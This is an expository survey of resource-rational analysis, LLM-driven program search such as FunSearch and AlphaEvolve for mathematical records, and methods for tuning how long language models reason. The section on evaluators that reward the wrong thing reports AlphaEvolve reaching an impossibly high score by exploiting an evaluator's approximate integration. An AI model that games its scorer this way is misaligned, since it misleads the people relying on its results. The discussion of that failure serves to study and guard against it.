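People may only need to compare a handful of heuristics, not billions of strategies. Lieder proposes that they learn to predict, from a few features of a problem, how well each heuristic they know will work and how long it will take. They then use the heuristic with the best predicted result after subtracting the value of the time. In his experiments, people who thought too little learned to think more, and people who thought too much learned to think less. The view that people improve their programs without necessarily reaching the best one fits the evidence better than the claim that they are optimal.

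### Whether costs can explain anything

A theorist who can freely choose how much time or effort a computation is assumed to take may be able to make any behaviour look optimal. In the sampling example, taking one sample is best if a sample takes a second. If people take three, the theorist can say that a sample takes only a fifth of a second, which makes three the best number. Halpern and Pass faced the same objection to their explanations of cooperation, and the fifth step of resource-rational analysis, in which researchers revise their assumptions after a failed prediction, seems open to it too.

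Cognitive scientists do not agree on what the mind's limits are, as Musslick and Masís point out in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, so independent knowledge of those limits cannot yet settle the matter. The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet people cannot follow two conversations at once. One explanation is that both conversations need the same language areas, and that sharing these areas makes language faster to learn. In that case, the limit results from a trade-off between learning quickly and doing two things at once. Practice can also loosen some limits, so that people can do two tasks together that they once had to do in turn. The machine is then partly a product of the programs it has run, which is left out of theories that treat the machine as fixed.

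Lewis and colleagues answer that a researcher selects the optimal program only by its utility, not by its fit to the data. This keeps the data from influencing the choice of program once the machine is fixed, but they also allow researchers to estimate features of the machine from data. A better safeguard is to estimate a feature of the machine, such as the time a sample takes, in one condition and use it to predict behaviour in another. If a sample takes a fifth of a second and acting takes one second, three samples are best. If the experimenter makes acting take five seconds and the sample time stays the same, people should take about nine. If they kept taking three, that would be evidence against the theory.

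Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends the revisions themselves in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*. He compares them to research on gravity after Newton, which used differences between predicted and observed orbits as evidence about details the theory had left out. Similarly, a gap between optimal and actual behaviour can reveal a mental limit that nobody had considered. Researchers then add this limit to the model, derive a new optimum and look for the next gap.

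The comparison holds only if each new limit also helps to explain something else. The preference for planning forwards partly meets this condition. It appeared in the spider task and then improved predictions in the travel task, although the researchers re-estimated its strength for that task. People can also fall short of the theory's standard. In choices among several gambles, Lieder and his colleagues found that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

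### Whether heuristics need an optimum

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others argue that people rely on simple heuristics suited to their surroundings, and that the idea of an optimum adds nothing. These heuristics use very little information. One uses a single cue, and another counts the cues in favour of each option without weighting them by importance. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, showed mathematically and with data that a few examples are enough to make substantial progress in learning such heuristics.

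Much of this is compatible with bounded optimality, since a person can run the best program without calculating that it is the best. The two approaches differ over where a list of heuristics comes from and what determines which one people use. Optimisation can answer both questions. Lieder describes an algorithm that searched for the best way to choose among gambles when looking at each payoff cost the equivalent of one cent and no payoff exceeded 25 cents. In one environment, it found a heuristic that nobody had described before, which is to check only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first gamble that offers about 16 cents or more. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, with an aspiration level that the algorithm calculated. In a later experiment, people used this heuristic very often in environments where it was the best one.

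When a single heuristic already describes behaviour well, as best-first search did for one group in the spider experiments, the optimum adds little to the description. It is more useful for predicting what people will do when the environment changes and for deciding what to teach them. For example, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* computes the best heuristics for the same kind of clicking task to teach them to people who plan less well.

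## Language models that write programs to find mathematical constructions

Some open problems in mathematics ask for a single object with extreme properties, such as the largest set of points that obeys a certain rule. The solution is the object itself, which anyone can check without knowing how it was found. Even so, searching for a program that produces the object can work better than searching for the object directly. Since 2023, researchers have set several records by having language models write such programs.

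### How FunSearch works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. FunSearch suits the same kind of problem as Levin's universal search, but runs only the programs a language model proposes.

The user supplies an evaluator, which is code that scores a solution, and usually a skeleton, which is a program with one function left for the language model to write. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

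1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the output.
4. FunSearch stores the new version for later prompts, unless the program exceeded a time or memory limit or gave an invalid output.

The language model does not learn during the search, so all the improvement comes from selection. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours, it deletes the half of the populations whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one from the best program of a surviving population. This keeps the search from spending all its samples on one unproductive approach. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

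### From a program to a cap set

The main example is the cap set problem, which concerns vectors of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. These vectors are added position by position, with 3 counting as 0, 4 as 1 and so on. A cap set is a set of these vectors in which no three different vectors add up to all zeros. For $n = 2$, the vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. If the set also included (2,2), it would no longer be a cap set, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which counts as (0,0). No cap set in two dimensions has more than four vectors.

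Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around $3^{1600}$.

The skeleton gives every vector a priority, then repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not complete a forbidden triple. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities, and the search starts from one that gives every vector the same priority. If ties go to whichever vector comes first in counting order, the skeleton then selects exactly the vectors made up of 0s and 1s, which in eight dimensions form a cap set of $2^8 = 256$ vectors.

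The best function FunSearch found gives a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any found before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached this size. The function assigns each vector a priority that depends partly on whether entries at equal distances from its two ends are the same. The researchers worked out an explicit description of the set by reading and simplifying the code.

A related question is how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, the growth rate is

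$$C = \sup_n \; c_n^{1/n}$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on $C$, and the one with 512 vectors gives $512^{1/8} \approx 2.18$. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the program that generated this set treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. This symmetry would have been much harder to notice in a list of vectors. The researchers then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made larger cases manageable and raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is still 2.756.

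### Short programs and structured objects

The record for $C$ comes from an admissible set of 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this is why FunSearch can handle such large cases. Loosely speaking, FunSearch looks for objects with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. It favours short programs when building prompts, and its language model has learned from code written by people, which tends to be orderly.

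Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use a graph problem to explain the advantage of searching among programs. The task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary local search adds or removes one line at a time until no change improves the score, and it can get stuck at a messy arrangement far from the best. The best arrangement has a short description in code, and many different programs produce it. The messy arrangements may not correspond to any simple program, so a search among programs is less likely to get stuck at them.

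This helps only if the best object is structured, and most objects are not. Fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs are more than ten bits shorter than an $n$-bit object, so fewer than one $n$-bit object in a thousand can be produced by one. Good solutions to some problems also look irregular. For one problem in analysis, the best function that Georgiev and colleagues found has 50,000 steps of uneven height. No simple formula seems to give the heights, but a program of modest length can find them by searching. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not distinguish a program that builds an object directly from one that searches for hours to find it.

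### Building an object or searching for it

FunSearch's successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can evolve either kind of program, and its users have to choose which. It runs a loop similar to FunSearch's with stronger language models. It edits files of up to hundreds of lines instead of one short function, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions.

| What evolves | What one proposal from the language model provides | Example |
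|---|---|---|
| The object itself | One candidate | An early attempt at an autocorrelation problem |
| A program that builds the object | One candidate for each size tested | FunSearch's cap sets |
| A program that searches for the object | The best of perhaps millions of candidates | AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods |

Novikov and colleagues suggest evolving programs that build the mathematical object directly when good solutions are highly symmetric, and programs that search for it when they are not. Search programs also make better use of the language model, because a call to the model usually takes far more computation than scoring a candidate. If scoring takes a tenth of a millisecond, a search program that runs for 100 seconds can try a million candidates after a single call.

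In this search mode, each program starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The program is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to score highest early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to score highest later. The final object often comes from a series of specialised programs, and the program that made the last improvement might do badly from a random start.

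AlphaEvolve used search programs to find methods for multiplying matrices. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which gives the $n^{2.81}$ in Hutter's example, takes 49 multiplications of individual numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote a standard optimisation program until the program found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Applying the method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix increases the saving. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns take $48^6$ multiplications instead of $49^6$, about 12% fewer. The evaluator scored each search program on how few multiplications its methods needed and how often it found such methods, but not on its speed.

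Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published record on one autocorrelation problem was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, but it cost 15 to 30 times less for the same amount of text. On a harder problem, the small model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

### One record or a rule for every size

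Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of an earlier set of more than 50 problems and beat it on about 20%.

For most of the 67 problems, a good object of one particular size was enough, so the researchers used search mode, which optimises the solution to a single task. They also tried a "generalizer mode", in which a program has to produce good objects for any size $n$ and is scored by its average over a range of sizes. This mode optimises the program over a task distribution, as in Russell and Subramanian's definition, although the score does not generally include running time.

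The researchers used both modes on a version of the Kakeya needle problem. It starts with $n$ triangles, each with a height of 1 and a base of $1/n$, leaning at different angles. The task is to slide them along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. They cover an area of 1/2 if they do not overlap. The researchers compared AlphaEvolve's results with a construction by Uri Keich for $n$ equal to powers of two.

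In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat Keich's construction within 5 to 10 rounds, or one to two hours. Most of its arrangements were irregular and suggested no obvious rule for other values of $n$. In generalizer mode, its first programs did worse than Keich's construction for large $n$. After the researchers suggested starting from that construction, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that extended it to values of $n$ that are not powers of two. These programs wasted area when $n$ was just above a power of two, and the researchers reduced this waste with further prompting.

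Generalizer mode did better on a related problem about a grid of $p \times p \times p$ points, where $p$ is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. The task is to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

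points. For $p = 13$, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The first two terms match the best earlier bound, so the improvement is small.

An evaluator can fully check a record construction for one size, but it can test a general rule on only finitely many primes, so a rule for all primes needs a proof. Deep Think, another Google system, derived proofs for several of these constructions. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

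Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalised better when the prompts showed earlier solutions only for small $n$. They think having less data encouraged more fundamental ideas.

### How much the search among programs adds

Most of the evidence that searching among programs beats searching for the object directly comes from experience, not controlled experiments. Novikov and colleagues showed that AlphaEvolve does worse without features such as the evolving population or the background information in prompts, but every version they tested wrote programs, so their tests did not compare the two approaches.

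For their first problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to propose a mathematical function directly. Each call to the language model provided only one function, so the evaluator also tried thousands of simple variations on each. The results were poor, and the researchers later had much more success with search mode. But this is not a fair comparison, because they were new to the system during the first attempt and their evaluator had a serious flaw.

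Conventional optimisation, which adjusts the object's numbers directly, has sometimes done better than AlphaEvolve. On the problem with the irregular step function, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which adjust all the numbers at once in the direction that improves the score. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also began to use gradients and reached 0.961. On a similar problem, the mathematician Damek Davis tried several optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

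Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether the evolutionary machinery is necessary. Their first baseline asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems, giving each method \$20 per problem. The first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

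The formulation of the problem made more difference than the search method. For one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the test improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make the search easier, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The range of programs and objects a search can reach may therefore matter more than how it searches them. The mail sorter is a similar case, since one extra instruction allowed a better program than the provably best list.

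The systems still differ in performance. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system, which beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

By 2026, mathematicians were also using language models without this kind of evolutionary search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an open problem about paths in networks. It also describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which produced several papers with little human help.

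### When the program is the product

Once a search program has found a record-setting construction, it has no further use. Halving its running time would not improve that construction, although a faster program can try more candidates before its time runs out. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also produce programs that are themselves the goal, because people will run them on many future tasks.

FunSearch wrote a program for bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a rule assigns each to a bin, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, picks the bin with the least room that can still hold the item. FunSearch's rules often use that bin only if the item would leave almost no space in it. Otherwise they pick a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item would fit. In one test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than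 a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more than that minimum. The rule also worked on larger problems than those in its training set.

AlphaEvolve found a similar rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule gives each machine that can run the job the score

$$-\left(r_c + r_m + \frac{r_m}{r_c} + \frac{r_c}{r_m}\right)$$

$r_c$ and $r_m$ are the shares of the machine's free processing capacity and free memory that the job would use. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The first scores higher because the second would probably run out of processors with a lot of memory left over. According to Novikov and colleagues, the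 rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The rule's own score depends on the capacity it recovers, not on its running time, which is presumably negligible for such a short formula.

AlphaEvolve scores kernels by their running time. A kernel is a low-level program that performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. A matrix multiplication kernel splits large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing block sizes, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes to develop the rule and the other half to test it. The kernels ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with one designed by experts, and Google's Gemini models took 1% less time to train. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%.

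Every block size gives the same product, so the only way to improve the kernel is to make it faster. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's problem, with a fixed machine, a distribution of tasks and a score that falls with delay. Search mode only sets a limit on running time, whereas the kernel's score falls as its running time increases. The search for the rule took days, but Google needs to do it only once and saves time whenever the kernel runs.

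Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's own account of the system's first year, lists further uses of this kind, including rules that reduced the extra data written by Google's Spanner database by 20% and better rules for managing a computer's cache. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to computing on encrypted data with Google's chips. AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to an announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

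### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

A search that tries many programs is likely to find any flaw in its evaluator. Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 101 evenly spaced points. If a function has a spike 100 units high at each of those points and is zero elsewhere, the evaluator estimates its area as 100. If each spike is a millionth of a unit wide, the true area is about 0.01.

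Similarly, in the first attempt by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the evaluator's approximate integration. They would now allow only functions made of steps of fixed width. For matrix multiplication, the evaluator rounds the numbers in each proposed method to the nearest whole or half number so that it can check the method exactly.

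An evaluator can also be too strict to guide the search. If it accepted only perfect arrangements of 593 spheres, an arrangement with one slight overlap would score no better than a random one. The evaluator that Georgiev and colleagues used adds up the overlaps instead, so even a small reduction in the total improves the score. Once the total is small enough, they can prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

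Random errors can inflate the highest score even when the evaluator is right on average. If 50 equally good programs receive scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in programs that answer competition mathematics questions by combining several calls to a language model. The programs that automated searches selected lost more than 10% of their accuracy on new questions, and did worse than taking the model's most common answer over several attempts. The new questions were probably harder, but accuracy also fell when the researchers repeated the original evaluation more times. They recommend retesting the most promising programs before choosing one.

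Experts usually have to design the evaluator, and the score does not include their work. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. The two accounts may be compatible, because some requirements become clear only after the first results.

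## Language models that decide how long to reason

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models to write programs, but a language model is also part of a program. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Developers surround the model with code that supplies its input, stores its output and runs its tools. The weights and this code together form an agent program, which stays the same from one question to the next, while each run uses computation to produce a single answer.

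Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each additional token (a word or piece of a word) takes more time and money. With the same weights, a model can produce a few dozen tokens for one question and tens of thousands for another, so a good program has to adjust the length of its reasoning to suit each question.

### A workload of easy and hard questions

In an invented example, 80% of the questions a model receives are easy and 20% are hard. A short program answers almost at once, using 1 unit of compute per question, and gets 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right. A long program reasons at length about every question, using 10 units each, and gets 97% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones right. Each right answer earns 1 point, and each unit of compute subtracts 0.01 points.

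| Program | Right answers | Average cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short on every question | 84% | 1 unit | 0.830 |
| Long on every question | 93.6% | 10 units | 0.836 |
| Long on hard questions only | 92% | 2.8 units | 0.892 |
| The same, with half a unit for sorting each question | 92% | 3.3 units | 0.887 |

The long program narrowly beats the short one overall, but it wastes effort on easy questions, where it scores 0.87 to the short program's 0.94. On hard questions it scores 0.70 to the short program's 0.39. A program that reasons at length only on hard questions does much better than either, even counting the effort of sorting the questions.

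The sorting does not have to be very accurate. If it puts 10% of each kind of question in the wrong group, the score falls from 0.887 to about 0.875. Sorting beats the long program if it misplaces less than about 43% of each kind.

The best program also depends on how many points are deducted per unit of computation. If sorting is accurate and uses half a unit per question, reasoning at length about every question is best when the deduction is below about 0.0024 points per unit, and answering every question briefly is best when it is above about 0.035. Between those values, sorting the questions is best.

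### How much models overthink

Early reasoning models often kept working after they had an answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) counted how many times QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 solved the same maths problem within one response. Most responses contained two to four solutions, and one from QwQ-32B-Preview contained 13. The models tended to produce more solutions on the easier test sets.

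In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard questions. A typical easy question is how long a one-metre rod is in centimetres. The hard ones include logic puzzles, graph problems and competition mathematics. Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so the same weights can act as either a short or a long program.

| Model | Reasoning | Right, easy | Right, hard | Reasoning tokens, easy | All tokens, hard |
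|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 95.9% | 14.0% | 0 | 2,223 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 98.1% | 47.7% | 1,588 | 13,858 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Off | 96.9% | 18.9% | 0 | 1,501 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | On | 98.3% | 55.5% | 1,632 | 12,057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 97.4% | 32.1% | 0 | 2,229 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 99.3% | 58.3% | 706 | 14,035 |

As in the invented workload, reasoning adds little on easy questions and a lot on hard ones. But these models already adjust their length. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4 used about 20 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones. If 80% of its questions were easy, turning reasoning off for those would save about 17% of its tokens and lower its overall accuracy by 1.5 points. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the saving would be about 35%, with a loss of 1.1 points. (These estimates leave out the tokens in the easy answers themselves.)

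The contrast between the two sets comes partly from how the researchers chose them. They kept a general easy question only if another model answered it correctly eight times out of eight. They kept a hard type of task only if a small model with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B-A22B without reasoning by more than 10 percentage points. Ordinary workloads contain many questions between these extremes.

Developers now often let users choose among several effort levels. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these levels in eight models. Two of its benchmarks test agents, which call the model repeatedly over many steps. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. At the higher level, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously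 solved.

Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, so their results do not show that longer reasoning made those eight tasks harder. When they repeated runs on a different benchmark, tasks switched from success to failure about as often as chance would predict.

The evidence on cost is clearer. Sun and colleagues looked at the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in software projects. As effort increased, the average cost of these tasks rose from \$0.27 to \$1.24, and the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that every level solved.

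Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. It reread a growing record of its work at each call, so the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as those at low effort. Optimising each call separately can therefore make the whole program worse.

More effort can also lower average accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that maximum effort lowered it for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and for GPT-5.2 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. It recommends starting at medium or high effort on a representative set of tasks and going higher only if the extra accuracy justifies the cost and delay. This method finds a good fixed setting for a task distribution but does not adjust effort for individual questions.

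Users have trouble making this choice because even after a successful run, they cannot tell whether a lower level would have been enough. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning to what economists call a credence good, such as a repair that the customer cannot judge to be necessary or not. The user pays for the tokens, and the company that sells them has little financial reason to use fewer unless customers can compare prices for the same result.

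### Training with a penalty on length

Developers can build the choice of length into the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to training questions, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score counts only correctness, a right answer earns the same whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. The simplest correction, described in *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025), is the reward

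$$R_{\lambda}(x,y) = \mathbb{I}\{y = y^*\} - \lambda \cdot len(y)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the model's response and $y^*$ is the right answer. The first term is 1 if the response is right and 0 otherwise, $len(y)$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Averaged over the training questions, this reward has the same form as the scores in the invented workload. It does not set a length for each question, so the model can learn to use short answers for some questions and long ones for others.

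The penalty $\lambda$ has to be in the right range. In the invented workload, where $\lambda$ applies per unit instead of per token, the reward favours long reasoning only on hard questions when $\lambda$ is between about 0.0022 and 0.044. Above that range, short answers get a higher reward even on hard questions. *Thinking Fast and Right* warns that a large $\lambda$ can make a model collapse into overly short, wrong answers.

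A penalty on reasoning length that suits a trained model can be too high for one that is still learning. Suppose that early in training, long reasoning raises the chance of solving a hard question only from 5% to 10%. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit, the nine extra units of reasoning subtract 0.09 points, while the better chance of success adds only 0.05 on average. Training then discourages long reasoning before the model has had enough practice to benefit from it.

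Rewarding a model for shorter answers can cause an early collapse. Light-R1's training method limits this reward to prevent that, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Short-RL penalises length only in correct answers, which can make training more stable, according to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. A wrong answer then earns nothing at any length, so the model gains no advantage by giving up early. But users also pay for the tokens in wrong answers, so this reward no longer matches the score they care about.

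NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) cuts responses off at a maximum length instead of penalising each token. Combined with changes to the training algorithm, this shortened output by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than all earlier methods in the comparison. NVIDIA attributes earlier losses of accuracy to poor optimisation, not to the simplicity of the penalty.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) used a penalty that adapts during training. Responses became 28% shorter for Qwen3-8B and 40% shorter for Qwen3-32B, with accuracy losses of up to 2.5 points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the price of tokens and the value of a right answer. The training questions were all mathematical, but the tests also covered other subjects.

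One early method took its reward from the value of computation. In De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, the reward for a chain of reasoning $z$ is

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

In this formula $y$ is the right answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives it without reasoning, and $\pi(y \mid z,x)$ is the probability after reasoning. The last term multiplies the number of reasoning tokens, $l(z)$, by a per-token penalty $\gamma$.

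For example, suppose a chain of reasoning is scored by how much it raises the natural log of the right answer's probability, minus a penalty of 0.01 per token. Without reasoning, the model gives the right answer a probability of 5%. A chain of 40 tokens raises this to 80%, and one of 60 tokens raises it to 90%. The shorter chain scores about 2.37 and the longer one about 2.29, because the extra 20 tokens add about 0.12 to the log-probability but 0.20 to the penalty.

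The training loop has four steps:

1. The model writes four chains of reasoning for each question.
2. The formula scores each chain, using the model's own probabilities.
3. The loop discards every chain that scores below the average for its question.
4. The algorithm trains the model to imitate the remaining chains, then repeats the process with the new weights.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared this method with STaR, which trains a model on reasoning chains of any length that lead to right answers. The tests covered science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. In the table, a question is easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning.

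| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens | Tokens, hard | Tokens, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new method | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new method | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

The new method used 23% fewer tokens with the smaller model and 32% fewer with the larger one. The accuracy gains were within the margins of error. The smaller model also adjusted its reasoning more to difficulty. Its reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% shorter under STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% under both methods, so it learned to reason less but not to adjust better to difficulty.

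The value of a computation is normally estimated beforehand, but this reward measures the benefit afterwards, using the right answer. When answering a new question, the trained model has neither the right answer nor the formula, so it relies on patterns it has learned about when reasoning tends to help.

One set of weights can also learn to reason under several different token penalties. Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained its 2026 model Inkling with instructions that specified different effort levels, each with a matching penalty per token. A user who changes the effort level selects a different program without changing the weights. During training, Inkling's reasoning became terser and lost some of its grammar, although the reward did not specify this style.

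### Routing between models or modes

A router estimates how hard a question is, chooses a model or mode, and then runs it. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, gave an early account of what such a choice could achieve. They define the best setting for a question $q$ as

$$\theta^*_q(N) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\theta} \; E_{y \sim Target(\theta, N, q)} \left[\mathbb{I}\{y = y^*(q)\}\right]$$

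Here $N$ is the computing budget, $\theta$ is a way of using it, and $Target(\theta, N, q)$ is the distribution of answers to question $q$. The formula fixes the amount of computation for each question and optimises how the model uses it. For instance, the model can write many independent answers, revise one answer repeatedly, or search through partial solutions using a second model that scores each step.

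Snell and colleagues sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty for a PaLM 2 model, then chose the best method for each level. Easy problems benefited most from repeated revision, while harder ones needed a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. No search method made much progress on the hardest problems. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched or beat a standard method that used up to four times as much computation, for example by generating 16 answers instead of 64.

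That saving does not count the computation used to sort problems by difficulty. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each problem from 2,048 sampled answers, far more than the 48 they saved by using 16 instead of 64. They acknowledge this omission and suggest that a system could reuse some of the samples when it answers. Their results show how much computation good sorting could save, but a practical system would need to sort problems with much less computation.

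In a comparison with a model about 14 times larger, extra computation at the time of answering was often the better use of resources on easier problems, especially when the model would answer relatively few questions. On the hardest problems, training a larger model was better. The comparison counts the computation for both training and answering, so the best choice depends on how often people will use the model.

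*SETS* (2025) instead defines the best setting as the one that performs best on a whole dataset within an average budget. In the invented workload, a designer with a budget of 5 units who had to use one setting for every question could only choose the short program, which is right 84% of the time. A router could reach 92% using 2.8 units, so requiring one setting would make the answers worse than the budget allows.

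A router can identify easy questions from probabilities the model already has to calculate, which adds almost no computation. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026), the first token of the reasoning determines whether the model R1-1.5B uses a short or a long mode. The router chooses short mode if the probability of the short-mode token exceeds a threshold. On 500 mathematics problems, a threshold of 0.75 sent 62 to short mode and gave an overall accuracy of 83.8%, while a threshold of 0.70 sent 155 and gave 82.2%.

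*When2Think* (2026) describes an "efficiency tax" that arises when a model saves tokens on hard questions that need the reasoning. Its method trains a model to decide whether to reason and for how long. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it used 27.9% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to three of them.

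Agent tasks are harder to sort by difficulty in advance. Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level from the task description and found no consistent advantage over choosing at random. A description such as "fix this error" may not reveal whether the repair takes a one-line change or a week of work. The agent learns more about the difficulty once it starts.

### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is a token budget. Qwen3 models, for example, can stop reasoning at a set limit and answer from what they have written so far. This works well if the reasoning behaves like an anytime algorithm, with a usable answer that improves steadily. If the model needs the first 90% of its reasoning to set up a calculation, stopping halfway may be no better than answering at once.

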